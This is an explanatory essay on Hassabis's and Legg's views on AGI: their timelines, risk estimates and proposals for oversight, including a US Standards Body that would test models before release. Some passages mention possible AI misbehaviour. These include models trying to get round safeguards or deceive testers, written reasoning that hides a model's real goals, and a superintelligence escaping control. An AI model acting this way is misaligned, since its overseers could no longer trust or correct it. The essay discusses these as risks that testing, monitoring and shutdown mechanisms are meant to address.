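# Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg on the risks of AGI and on building it

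## Who Hassabis and Legg are, and why they set out to build AGI

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg are AI researchers who, with Mustafa Suleyman, founded the London company DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Google bought the company in 2014, and as Google DeepMind it is now one of the leading AI developers. Both men have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. When DeepMind was a year old, Legg told an interviewer that human extinction would probably occur eventually and that technology would likely play a part in it (quoted in NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*). In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote that AI may soon pose nuclear and biological threats and that developers will need robust safeguards to keep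 control of systems that improve themselves.

They have been open about these worries with the people they hire. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, Legg used to raise the risks of AGI in job interviews to see how applicants reacted. Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, said that talking to him had made her worry about her children's future, but she took the job, as did many others. The reasons Hassabis and Legg give for building AGI despite the risks predate the company.

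### Two routes to DeepMind

Hassabis was a child chess prodigy. He finished school two years early, and at 17 he programmed *Theme Park*, a simulation game that sold millions of copies. After a computer science degree at Cambridge, he founded a games company, Elixir Studios, and then did a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London (UCL), according to Edge's *Demis Hassabis*. He studied memory and imagination, and the journal *Science* listed the research among its top ten breakthroughs of 2007, according to the profile *Demis Hassabis* from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI).

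Hassabis's interest in AI began with physics and philosophy as much as with games. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he describes being "haunted" as a child by questions about the nature of reality, including what time and gravity are and how each fits with the quantum world. He noticed that physicists had made little progress on some of these questions in fifty years, and he came to see AI as the tool that might help. In *Book Review*, summarising Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography, millicosm writes that by the end of his doctorate Hassabis expected AGI to solve science and medicine and to end poverty. This account comes through both a biographer and a reviewer, but it fits what Hassabis has since written.

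Legg, a New Zealander, trained in mathematics and worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, according to a notice for one of his talks (Upcoming, 2009). In 2003 he began a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, who had devised a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent machine. Legg's thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is about theoretical agents that learn to act well in environments they initially know nothing about. He and Hutter developed a measure of intelligence that scores an agent by the reward it can collect across all computable environments, with more weight given to simpler ones. An agent needs general ability to score well, since one that excels at only a single game scores almost nothing.

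He ended the thesis by asking whether building intelligent machines was a good idea, without quite answering. He reasoned that humans dominate the earth through intelligence, so a machine that far surpassed them would hold something close to absolute power. In his view, power amplifies intention and is neither good nor evil in itself. The result could be unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". Because ethical thinking tends to lag behind technology, he wanted people to start on the problem before such machines looked likely.

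The two met at UCL in 2009, when Legg was a postdoctoral researcher there. That year Legg set out a view of how to build AGI that explains much of what followed. He thought the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, believed that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct design, could produce anything safe. Legg thought that relying on a single, highly constrained project would almost certainly fail. He preferred a parent organisation that backed several promising teams and dropped those that made no progress. General ideas about safety would develop in the background until one team got seriously close to AGI, and the priority would then be to make that team's design as safe as possible. The plan depends on somebody noticing in time that a team is close, and being free to change priorities at that point. It is also slightly at odds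 with Legg's thesis, in which he had warned against leaving things late.

JPT's *DeepMind and Google* opens in August 2010 with Hassabis, then 34, naming AGI as his aim from a conference stage beside San Francisco Bay. Few researchers stated that goal at the time. He, Legg and Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis and a progressive activist, founded DeepMind that year. TIME describes their mission as solving intelligence by developing AGI, then using it to solve humanity's problems.

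Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, its largest European acquisition at the time, and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Legg, who had been chief scientist, became chief AGI scientist. He had also led the company's technical work on AGI safety, which by 2017 included a "big red button" for stopping a machine that behaves in unwanted ways. Hassabis was DeepMind's chief executive until August 2026 and is now its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

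### What they mean by AGI

Legg helped to give the field its name. In 2002 his former boss Ben Goertzel was planning a book about the old ambition of building thinking machines, at a time when a typical AI program did only one thing, such as playing poker or turning text into speech. Legg suggested adding "general" to the name, making it "artificial general intelligence", as he recalled in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. Neither man knew that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 paper. Legg was thinking of a field of study and did not define the term. Then people began to ask when AGI would arrive, which is hard to answer without a definition, and Legg now thinks he perhaps made a mistake in not providing one.

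Hassabis defines AGI as a system that can do everything the human mind can do. He argues that the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, so nobody can be sure a system is fully general until it matches the brain's whole range. Legg calls something close to this full AGI, but he also uses a lower standard, minimal AGI, for an AI that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He used nearly the same words on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. Superintelligence goes beyond both standards and refers to AI far more capable than any human, though Legg says he has never found a definition of it without serious problems.

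Hassabis's bar for AGI is much higher than the bar for minimal AGI. He has proposed training an AI system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Hardly any human could have done that, so a system could fail this test and still do everything people typically do. It would then count as minimal AGI but not as AGI in Hassabis's sense. In December 2025 Legg told Google DeepMind's podcast that he gave minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. If minimal AGI came in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. Quoting the 2028 date alongside Hassabis's definition therefore makes Legg's forecast seem several years earlier than it is.

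They would also test for it differently. Legg would begin with a large set of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would disqualify the system. If it passed, a team would get a month or two, with full access to its internals, to find an ordinary cognitive task it could not do. If they found none, he would call the system AGI for most practical purposes. Hassabis also wants an exhaustive search for gaps in the system's abilities, but he would first require several clear cases of invention, such as new physics or a game as elegant as Go.

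Neither man thinks anyone has reached AGI yet. In September 2026 Legg said it was too early to declare it, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Hassabis and Legg direct the institute, a platform for essays on AGI, with Manyika. In their launch essay, the three use Hassabis's definition of AGI and write that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, though they expect those gaps to close soon.

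Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Catastrophe is a broader term that also includes very large harms that people survive. Alignment means making an AI system behave as its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are, and it has been the main concern of Legg's safety team. People could still use an aligned system to cause a catastrophe, so Google DeepMind also tests whether its models will help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. Legg says that a bad result can mean not releasing a model.

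### The benefits they expect

Hassabis makes the larger claims. In his 2026 essay he compares AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire and says that the internet and the mobile phone are the wrong scale of comparison. He expects an impact "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". He shows no calculation, and the figure is better read as a statement of scale than as an estimate. It expresses his hopes, but such speed would also make the change harder to absorb. Industrialisation took generations, and societies spent much of that time working out how to live with it. At ten times the speed, they would have perhaps a decade to adapt to a much bigger change.

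Hassabis hopes for mostly scientific gains. When Manyika asked which benefits he most wanted to see, he put health first, especially diseases that most affect poorer parts of the world, and then energy, climate and the environment, through new materials and better-run power grids. For over twenty years he has dreamed of a virtual cell, a simulation realistic enough for biologists to run experiments on a computer, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in the laboratory, and use the laboratory only to check the results. In the longer term, he imagines a world in which resources no longer limit human progress. He says all of this depends on people building and deploying AGI responsibly, and in the same essay he proposes a US-led body to test the most capable models.

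Legg talks less about particular inventions and more about the character of the machine. He told TIME that many of the world's problems "could be helped by having an extremely capable and ethical intelligence system". Legg points out that people handle hard moral choices better when they stop and work through the consequences than when they go with their first instinct, and that some AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If developers can make that reasoning rigorous and tie it to sound values, he argues, an AI could in principle become more ethical than people because it would apply its principles more consistently, and its ethics might then improve along with its intelligence.

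He does not present this as solved. Somebody has to choose the values, and Legg acknowledges that there is no single human ethics. Developers must also check that a model's written reasoning reflects its actual goals. If it does not, the method gives them false confidence, which would be most dangerous with a very capable system.

Legg expects machines to go far beyond human intelligence because computers have much higher physical limits than the brain. The brain weighs a few pounds, runs on about 20 watts, and sends signals at around 100 or 200 cycles a second and some 30 metres a second. A data centre can draw 200 megawatts, run its channels at 10 billion cycles a second and send signals at the speed of light. Its power, frequency and signal speed are each at least a million times greater. The comparison is good evidence that the human brain is not the upper limit of intelligence, but it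 doesn't show how to turn the extra power into thought. Legg says that progress depends on understanding better how to build intelligent systems.

This expectation is why he is so interested in safety. He told Google DeepMind's podcast that if global competition makes it impossible to stop the development of superintelligence, people need to think very hard about how to make a superintelligence ethical. His argument depends largely on that condition. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, an American organisation that polls the public about AI, accepted in the same TIME profile that the risks are enormous and concluded that developers should halt. He and Legg largely agree on how much is at stake, but they disagree about whether stopping is possible and whether the alignment problem can be solved in time.

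Legg is hopeful about the economy, with reservations. He compares AGI to the Industrial Revolution, which harnessed energy to do mechanical work, and he expects machines that do cognitive work to bring new medicines and great wealth. He told Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, that AI would drive "all kinds of advances in science". He also thinks that a software team of 100 might shrink to 20 within a few years, and that a system in which people exchange labour for a share of what the economy produces may stop working. The "golden age" he describes depends on finding another way to share the wealth, and he says far too few people are working on one.

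### How far AlphaFold bears this out

The two men's best evidence is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system for which Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A protein starts as a string of amino acids and folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does in the body. Predicting the shape from the string had been an open problem for fifty years. An average protein could in principle fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways, too many for any computer to try. Over three or four decades, structural biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures with electron microscopes and other costly equipment. Hassabis says this was just about enough data for AlphaFold to learn what constrains the folding. It could then propose a structure for an unfamiliar protein within seconds. Over the following year, DeepMind ran it on all 200 million known proteins and, with the European Bioinformatics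 Institute, put the results in a free database.

AlphaFold supports a good part of what Hassabis says. It solved a long-standing scientific problem and worked faster than any laboratory could, and the company gave the results away. The medical benefit is further off, because researchers still have to confirm individual predictions by experiment, and knowing a protein's shape is an early step towards a drug. Hassabis says AlphaFold opens up opportunities in drug discovery, which is a fair claim and a more modest one than curing disease. Clean energy, an end to scarcity and a tenfold Industrial Revolution are forecasts that AlphaFold's results don't test.

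AlphaFold is also not a general system. Legg calls it very impactful but "very, very narrow", and he cites it to explain why the field needed a separate word for AGI. Hassabis's account of how DeepMind picks scientific problems suggests why he would not be satisfied with building more tools like AlphaFold instead of AGI, though its success could be taken as an argument for doing so. A problem suits today's methods if it has a vast space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. Plenty of scientific problems lack a clear objective, and Hassabis thinks the hardest part of research is asking the right question, which AlphaFold does not attempt. A general system might, and that is a serious reason to want AGI, but it depends on what such a system would do once it existed. AlphaFold's safe record offers little reassurance about the kind of machine that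 worries both men, because a program that predicts the shapes of molecules was never going to escape its makers' control.

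## Legg's forecasts and risk estimates, 2011 to 2026

In 2011, Legg gave his fullest set of numerical estimates of when human-level AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. He was answering eight questions from Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu. Between 2011 and 2013, Kruel asked researchers how they saw the risks of AI and published their replies. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) collects those replies.

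### The 2011 interview

Kruel first asked for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing, assuming favourable politics and economics and no wars or disasters. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050.

Kruel then asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction or human suffering, which Kruel ranked as worse. Legg said it depended a lot on definitions. His remark about eventual extinction comes from this answer, and he immediately drew "a big difference" between extinction within a year of something like human-level AI and extinction within a million years. He wrote "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for the one-year case, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged suffering quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so "pretty efficiently".

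It is tempting to read 5 to 50 per cent as Legg's overall probability of doom, but the range is narrower than that. Kruel had asked what would follow if somebody built AI badly, which leaves open how likely that is, and Legg's figure covers only the first year or so. Getting to an overall chance takes a number that he did not supply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 40 per cent chance that the first human-level AI is badly done, and that a well-made one would kill nobody in its first year. The chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI is then:

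- at the low end, 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 2 per cent
- at the high end, 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20, or 20 per cent

If the chance of badly done AI is 80 per cent, the results double. Neither calculation includes extinction in later years. Legg did not repeat Kruel's condition in his reply, so he may have been thinking of human-level AI in general, in which case no multiplication is needed. Either way, by giving a tenfold range he was mostly saying that he did not know.

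Business Insider later reported, in an article about Google's internal committee on AI, that Legg thought his team's advances "could be what finishes off the human race". As evidence it quoted his sentence about eventual extinction, but it left out the next sentence, about one year and a million years, which gave the time horizon. Over a million years the remark is hardly alarming, since a typical mammal species lasts about that long. The 5 to 50 per cent range would have been much better evidence that he was worried.

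The same article accurately quoted Legg as calling AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He ranked an engineered biological pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about that subject. The ranking does not show how large he thought either risk was.

He was also unsure how fast a human-level system might improve itself. He expected the people who understood the system to scale it up first, and the machine to take over the work afterwards. Progress from there "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even ideal algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from each addition of computing power.

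Kruel also asked about money and awareness. Legg wanted much more spending on the risks, but he thought the main obstacle was cultural and that serious study would stay on the fringe until people believed human-level AI could come within their lifetimes. He also worried that by the time mainstream researchers became alarmed, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

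Finally, Kruel asked what milestone would indicate that human-level AI was within five years. Legg suggested a machine that could learn to play a very wide range of games from raw visual input and controls, and apply what it understood about one game to others.

### The chicken-and-egg argument

Legg explained why he would build AGI before anyone had proved it safe when he answered Kruel's fourth question, whether researchers should first work out how to make AI provably friendly. He called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was, how to measure it or how a human-level AI would work, he argued, so they could hardly make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying in the meantime, but he expected abstract analysis to be very shaky without "a concrete and grounded understanding of AGI". His 2009 proposal to fund several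 AGI teams while general safety ideas developed in the background rests on the same reasoning.

Legg ended a talk in London on Halloween 2009 with what he called the Halloween Scenario, which Wood (2009) recounts in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg supposed that by the early 2020s ordinary desktop computers would perform a thousand trillion calculations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep neural networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, and the promising ones would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster, where a superintelligence might suddenly appear. There would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI, meaning AI that stays safe however intelligent it becomes. One of Wood's readers commented that such a theory probably had to wait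 until people understood AGI, and so might come too late.

A LessWrong reader objected to the chicken-and-egg answer, arguing that working towards an understanding of AGI is different from trying to build one. Researchers, the reader said, can study a space of possible designs, verify that it is safe and only then explore within it. Legg's own thesis was partly work of this kind, since he analysed ideal agents that no real computer could run. Later developments mostly favour Legg, though. The most capable systems turned out to be large networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and researchers have had to learn how they work by examining finished ones. In 2011 nobody could have checked whether a model's written reasoning matched its real aims, because models did not yet produce written reasoning.

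The objection gets stronger as systems become more capable, because researchers who already have a capable model can study it for as long as they like before training a bigger one. The chicken-and-egg argument is a good reason to start building but a much weaker reason to continue at full speed. Legg also did not say in 2011 how much understanding would be enough.

Google DeepMind researchers worked out a more careful version in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Legg is one of its 30 authors but is not listed as a core contributor. The researchers accept that developers have to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of them. They work on dangers whose source they can foresee and put off more speculative ones, including new risks from superintelligence, because safeguards are "much easier to design when it is known how capabilities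 will arise".

Putting off a risk is reasonable only if there will be time to deal with it later. Shah and colleagues assume that AI will not make large, sudden jumps in ability as long as computing power and research effort grow steadily. They also assume that safety research will speed up along with other AI research. In the near term, they expect AI to help both about equally, since both involve tasks such as writing code for experiments. They find it hard to predict which will gain more in the longer term. This is a better argument than the one Legg gave Kruel because it is clear what would make it fail.

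### Where the 2028 date came from

Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had made his prediction more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer who had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and that he had not changed his mind. At the end of 2009, he wrote in his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to quantify this forecast, the most likely year was still 2025, but the average was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He put 90 per cent of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

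Legg's 2028 date began as an average. In the Kruel interview he gave it as the year by which AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and he has used it that way since. The difference is perhaps a year, but his later dates moved more. If he left equal chances on either side of his 2009 range, he was giving AGI only a 5 per cent chance of arriving after 2036, whereas he told Kruel the chance of its arriving after 2050 was 10 per cent. He nevertheless wrote on 31 December 2011 that he was leaving his prediction unchanged. He seems to have been much surer of the middle of the distribution than of its far end.

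Legg based his 2009 forecast on trends in computing power and neuroscience. The speed of the fastest supercomputers had grown exponentially for decades, and he expected it to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He thought neuroscience would help because each discovery about how the brain learns narrowed the search. He guessed that within ten years some family of learned models would be good enough to do the job of the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

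Readers questioned his confidence. Carl Shulman commented that many people with similar knowledge disagreed, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong to justify such a narrow 90 per cent range. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as an expert who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," because he wanted AGI to arrive later than he had forecast.

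The blogger Al Fin argued in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so faster computers and better algorithms need not lead to it. This doubt was fair in 2009, when the approach had produced little, but it is harder to hold now. Shah and colleagues attribute most of the long-run progress in AI to more computing power, more data and more efficient algorithms, and no rival approach has achieved as much.

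### From 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Legg told TIME there was a 70 per cent chance that he and others would have solved alignment by 2028. "I have a feeling this is doable," he said, and he thought the answer might seem obvious in hindsight. He argued that some of the difficulties early researchers had foreseen, such as getting a machine to understand human values, had largely been dealt with, and that many pessimists had not updated their views. Google DeepMind was using much the same alignment techniques as everyone else for its coming Gemini model, but he expected to need "more interesting" ones a generation or two later.

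Legg saw a 30 per cent chance that nobody would know how to align human-level AI by the year he gave it an even chance of existing. Daniel Colson, the pollster who argued for a halt in the same profile, could have made his case from those two figures alone. Colson also thought social media had taught Americans not to assume that technology does good by default. In his institute's July 2023 poll, 62 per cent said they were concerned about AI and 21 per cent said they were excited. Legg's answer was that people can get it right and that the potential benefits are large, but this does not lower his 30 per cent estimate. That figure is not an estimate of the chance of extinction, because developers could fail to solve alignment and decide not to build human-level AI, or people could survive a badly aligned system.

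Legg repeated the 2028 date on the Dwarkesh Podcast that October. IBTimes UK's headline, *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*, omitted his 50% estimate.

The 2025 safety paper gives a more cautious timeline than Legg usually does. Shah and colleagues call themselves highly uncertain but find it plausible that powerful AI, a system that matches or beats the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, will arrive by 2030. That is far above minimal AGI, which is what Legg's 2028 date refers to. Because time may be short, they concentrate on safeguards that developers can add to current models at any point, and leave out theoretical work that might take many years. They also propose monitoring and access controls meant to limit the damage if a model turns out to be misaligned.

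In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a company post for a wider public, Dragan, Shah, Legg and colleagues (2025) wrote that AGI could arrive "within the coming years". They defined it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, which is closer to Legg's lower bar than to Hassabis's definition. Legg did not think developers could handle AGI alone. In Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), he called it a very powerful technology that "can and should be regulated".

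Legg is a director and the managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, which opened in September 2026. It opened with essays on economic policy for AGI, what a good future might look like, and keeping AI reasoning readable. It also reprinted Hassabis's July essay. The institute's essays carry a notice that they are not Google's official view. This gives researchers room to disagree with the company, but it also means the company is not bound by their recommendations.

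Legg told the Financial Times at the launch that AI was advancing "very, very fast" and that capability must not get ahead of safety, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Four days earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, had said that the industry must slow its releases of frontier models, without a full pause. Legg called the idea "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", Constantin reports, and said that people still had to discuss how it would work. His comments did not commit Google DeepMind to anything, but they differ from his usual position that competition may make superintelligence impossible to stop.

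After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, announced the AGI era, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Legg said AGI had not arrived. He doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. He kept his estimate of a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028, 凤凰网 reports.

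Ten weeks later, on 25 November 2026, he changed his forecast, putting the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at about 65 per cent. If "before 2028" means by the end of 2027, he had raised the odds and left only about thirteen months for it to arrive.

### How the forecasts have held up

Several of Legg's early predictions were good. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, which is undated but evidently from before 2010, he told Despres that AI would reach the mainstream around the mid-2010s and boom around 2020, with a decade of rapid progress after that. This is close to what happened. His supercomputer forecast was a little early. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest machine of 2020, reached nearly half the speed he had named, and an American machine exceeded his figure in 2022. He was right that researchers would not have a practical theory of safe AGI by the early 2020s, and that the subject would stay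 on the fringe until progress changed people's minds. TIME reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, used to dismiss his dates and came round in 2023.

Other forecasts came true late or in a different form. At the end of 2011 Legg predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2019 researchers had each of these abilities in separate programs. The closest match was probably DeepMind's own Gato, released in 2022, a single network that could chat, caption images, play video games and control a robot arm, but could not process sound. Researchers did, broadly speaking, develop the learned models he expected to stand in for the cortex, but they drew less on neuroscience than he had thought they would.

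Legg wrongly told Despres that the risks of advanced AI would start to matter in practice after machines passed human level. By his own account they haven't passed it yet, but his company already tests whether its models can help with biological weapons and hacking. He had also predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI when it came. In 2026 other people declared that it had come, and Legg denied it.

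Legg's main forecast, an even chance of AGI by 2028, is still open. It will be hard to judge even when the date arrives, because a 50 per cent forecast is compatible with either outcome. The new 65 per cent figure is slightly easier to test. It also isn't certain that Legg has always been forecasting the same thing. He told Kruel that "human level" was a rather vague term, and minimal AGI is a later and more precise idea.

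A review of 95 AI predictions, cited by Shah and colleagues, also gives reason to be wary of any date. Experts did no better than anyone else, and a great many predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. Legg's 2009 forecast, 16 to 19 years ahead, falls inside that window, but it stands out because he did not push the date back as it came closer. Large surveys of AI researchers have meanwhile moved towards his view. In 2016 they gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and in 2023 they brought that date forward to 2047. This is a much higher bar than Legg's.

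Legg has been far less open about the risk than about his dates. He gave his dates again in 2023, 2025 and 2026, but the published accounts of those interviews contain no new figure for extinction. The closest is the 70 per cent figure for alignment, which is not an estimate of extinction risk. He also signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but it gave no probability. He could fairly say that nobody had a good estimate in 2011 and nobody has one now, but he could still tell the public, without pretending to be precise, whether fifteen years of evidence have moved his own estimate towards 5 per cent or towards 50. Much of that evidence came from his own safety team, and in 2023 he said that other people had failed to update on it.

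## Hassabis's proposals for international oversight and a slower pace

In an interview with TIME in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT went viral, Hassabis urged his competitors to be more cautious. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, reversing Facebook's old motto. He thought AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could badly damage civilisation, and he compared some of the people building it to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. His appeal depended on other companies choosing to follow it, and most of his proposals since then have been attempts to make such caution enforceable.

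### The climate comparison and three institutions

That October, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Hassabis told The Guardian that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. Governments had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change, he said, and people were now living with the consequences, so "We can't afford the same delay with AI." One reader commenting on Slashdot's summary of the interview, *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, objected that the climate crisis is an existential threat and AI "is most definitely not". Hassabis had made a narrower claim about the consequences of acting late, and did not say that the two dangers were equally large or equally likely.

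Hassabis named three institutions that the world could learn from. He wanted to start with the weakest, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body whose scientists assess published research and report to governments. An AI version could tell governments what researchers agree on, but it could not make anyone act. The second was CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where mostly European states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. An AI version could pool researchers and computing power in the same way. Finally, Hassabis imagined that the world would "one day" have an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to audit AI projects, much as the agency's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

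Hassabis said that none of these models was "directly applicable". Inspection is probably the hardest part to apply to AI, because inspectors can weigh uranium but can't tell what an AI system can do by looking at the hardware, and developers can copy the system quickly.

The IPCC is also an odd model to start with for someone worried about delay, since governments set it up in 1988 and did not reach the Paris Agreement until 2015. But in 2023 Hassabis thought AGI was still a long way off. He said the systems of the day posed no real risk, though the next few generations might, once they could plan and remember. If so, there was time to begin with reports. By July 2026 he thought AGI was probably "only a few short years away", and he no longer put reports first.

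In 2023 he also said, almost in passing, that he could imagine a battery of 1,000 or even 10,000 tests, after which a model would earn a safety Kitemark, the British symbol for products that meet a standard. This idea is closer to what he eventually proposed than any of the three institutions.

### What the "CERN" was for

In 2023 Hassabis spoke of "a Cern for AI safety", which, taken literally, would study how to make AI safe while companies went on building it. In February 2025 he widened this to a CERN for AGI, an international collaboration on frontier AGI development that would try to make the technology as safe as possible. He wanted to pair it with an IAEA-like institute to watch for unsafe projects and a UN-like body through which many countries would help decide how to use the systems. That month he told Axios (2025) that cooperation "has to be international", since nations would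 otherwise compete, but he had no specific plan for achieving it.

Hassabis returned to the wider version in a Bloomberg interview in January 2026. He said it had always been his dream that the people building AGI would "collaborate, you know, in a scientific way" as it got closer. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) excerpts a newsletter by Robert Wright that quotes the interview.

A safety laboratory could operate alongside the commercial race, but a joint AGI project would have to end that race, at least for the final stage, because Google, OpenAI and the others would be handing over the technology they are competing to build. A joint project would also give one organisation enormous power, and it is hard to reconcile with Legg's 2009 case for backing several teams instead of one central project.

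Few people thought governments were ready for it. At Davos that same week, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, told Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Six months later, Hassabis proposed something much easier to set up.

### The Standards Body

In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. It gave him an opportunity to put forward a plan on which he had already spent months briefing the administration, other lab leaders and European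 officials. He published the plan on 14 July.

Hassabis proposed that the US set up a Standards Body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. The Standards Body would likewise get most of its money from the AI industry and answer to the federal government. It would need a lot of money to hire first-rate researchers and run large-scale tests.

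Suppose that a company has just trained a model called Heron, an invented example. Under the plan, Heron would go through these steps:

1. The company runs Heron on the Standards Body's benchmarks. Heron reaches the thresholds, so it counts as a frontier model and its maker as a frontier lab. The Body encourages the lab to publish technical details, vet key staff, guard its systems against intruders and pay for enough safety research.
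2. The lab shares Heron with the Body up to 30 days before release. Testers, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security is at stake, check whether Heron can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether it tries to get round its safeguards or deceive people, and whether they can read its reasoning.
3. The testers find that Heron gives real help with a dangerous pathogen. While the scheme is voluntary, the lab can fix the problem, wait, or release Heron anyway. Once the tests have proved reliable and the government has made them compulsory, Heron cannot enter the US market until it passes.
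4. After release, the lab and the Body work together on any critical weaknesses that come to light.

If the risks became serious enough, the Body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

Hassabis wants the Body to update its benchmarks regularly, perhaps every quarter, and to exempt models below the frontier. If the Body keeps raising the threshold, a model as capable as Heron would fall below it in a year or two and escape testing, although it could give the same help with the same pathogen. This is a realistic concern, since Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models that no government controls could have dangerous capabilities. The Body could prevent this by keeping a fixed threshold for each dangerous ability, alongside a moving one for general capability.

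The plan is more modest than a CERN for AGI. The labs would go on competing, and the Body would check what they made. It resembles an American version of the IAEA for AI, or a legally binding Kitemark.

Hassabis's proposal is close to what his rivals want. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares it with plans from Amodei and from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. All three want independent testing before release and a single US-led body that can restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. They differ over how much power to give the government. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases, like the one that certifies aircraft, whereas Hassabis would start with a voluntary scheme and an industry-funded organisation. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since asked for mandatory national safety requirements,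 including common tests, rules for reporting incidents and shared measures of how close AI is to improving itself.

### Objections to the plan

The companies under inspection would pay the inspectors. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a majority-independent board that included winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. But in the proposal itself he wrote only that the board should include independent experts, which would still allow an industry majority. The labs would also help to devise the early tests, though Hassabis wants the Body to develop its own later and keep them secret, so that developers cannot train their models to pass. The companies might also use the rules to keep smaller competitors out. A Slashdot reader voiced this suspicion in 2023, writing that the big players wanted to "set up the obstacle course for the little players". Hassabis has a fair answer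 to this, since he would exempt start-ups and universities unless they built a frontier model.

Hassabis's proposal for a US-led body also seems to retreat from his earlier view that cooperation has to be international, though he calls the body a starting point for shared standards. The rules would cover any frontier model sold in the US, wherever its makers were based. This would give foreign companies a reason to comply if they want American customers. The rules would do little about companies that don't want those customers, or about a model that anyone can download from a server abroad.

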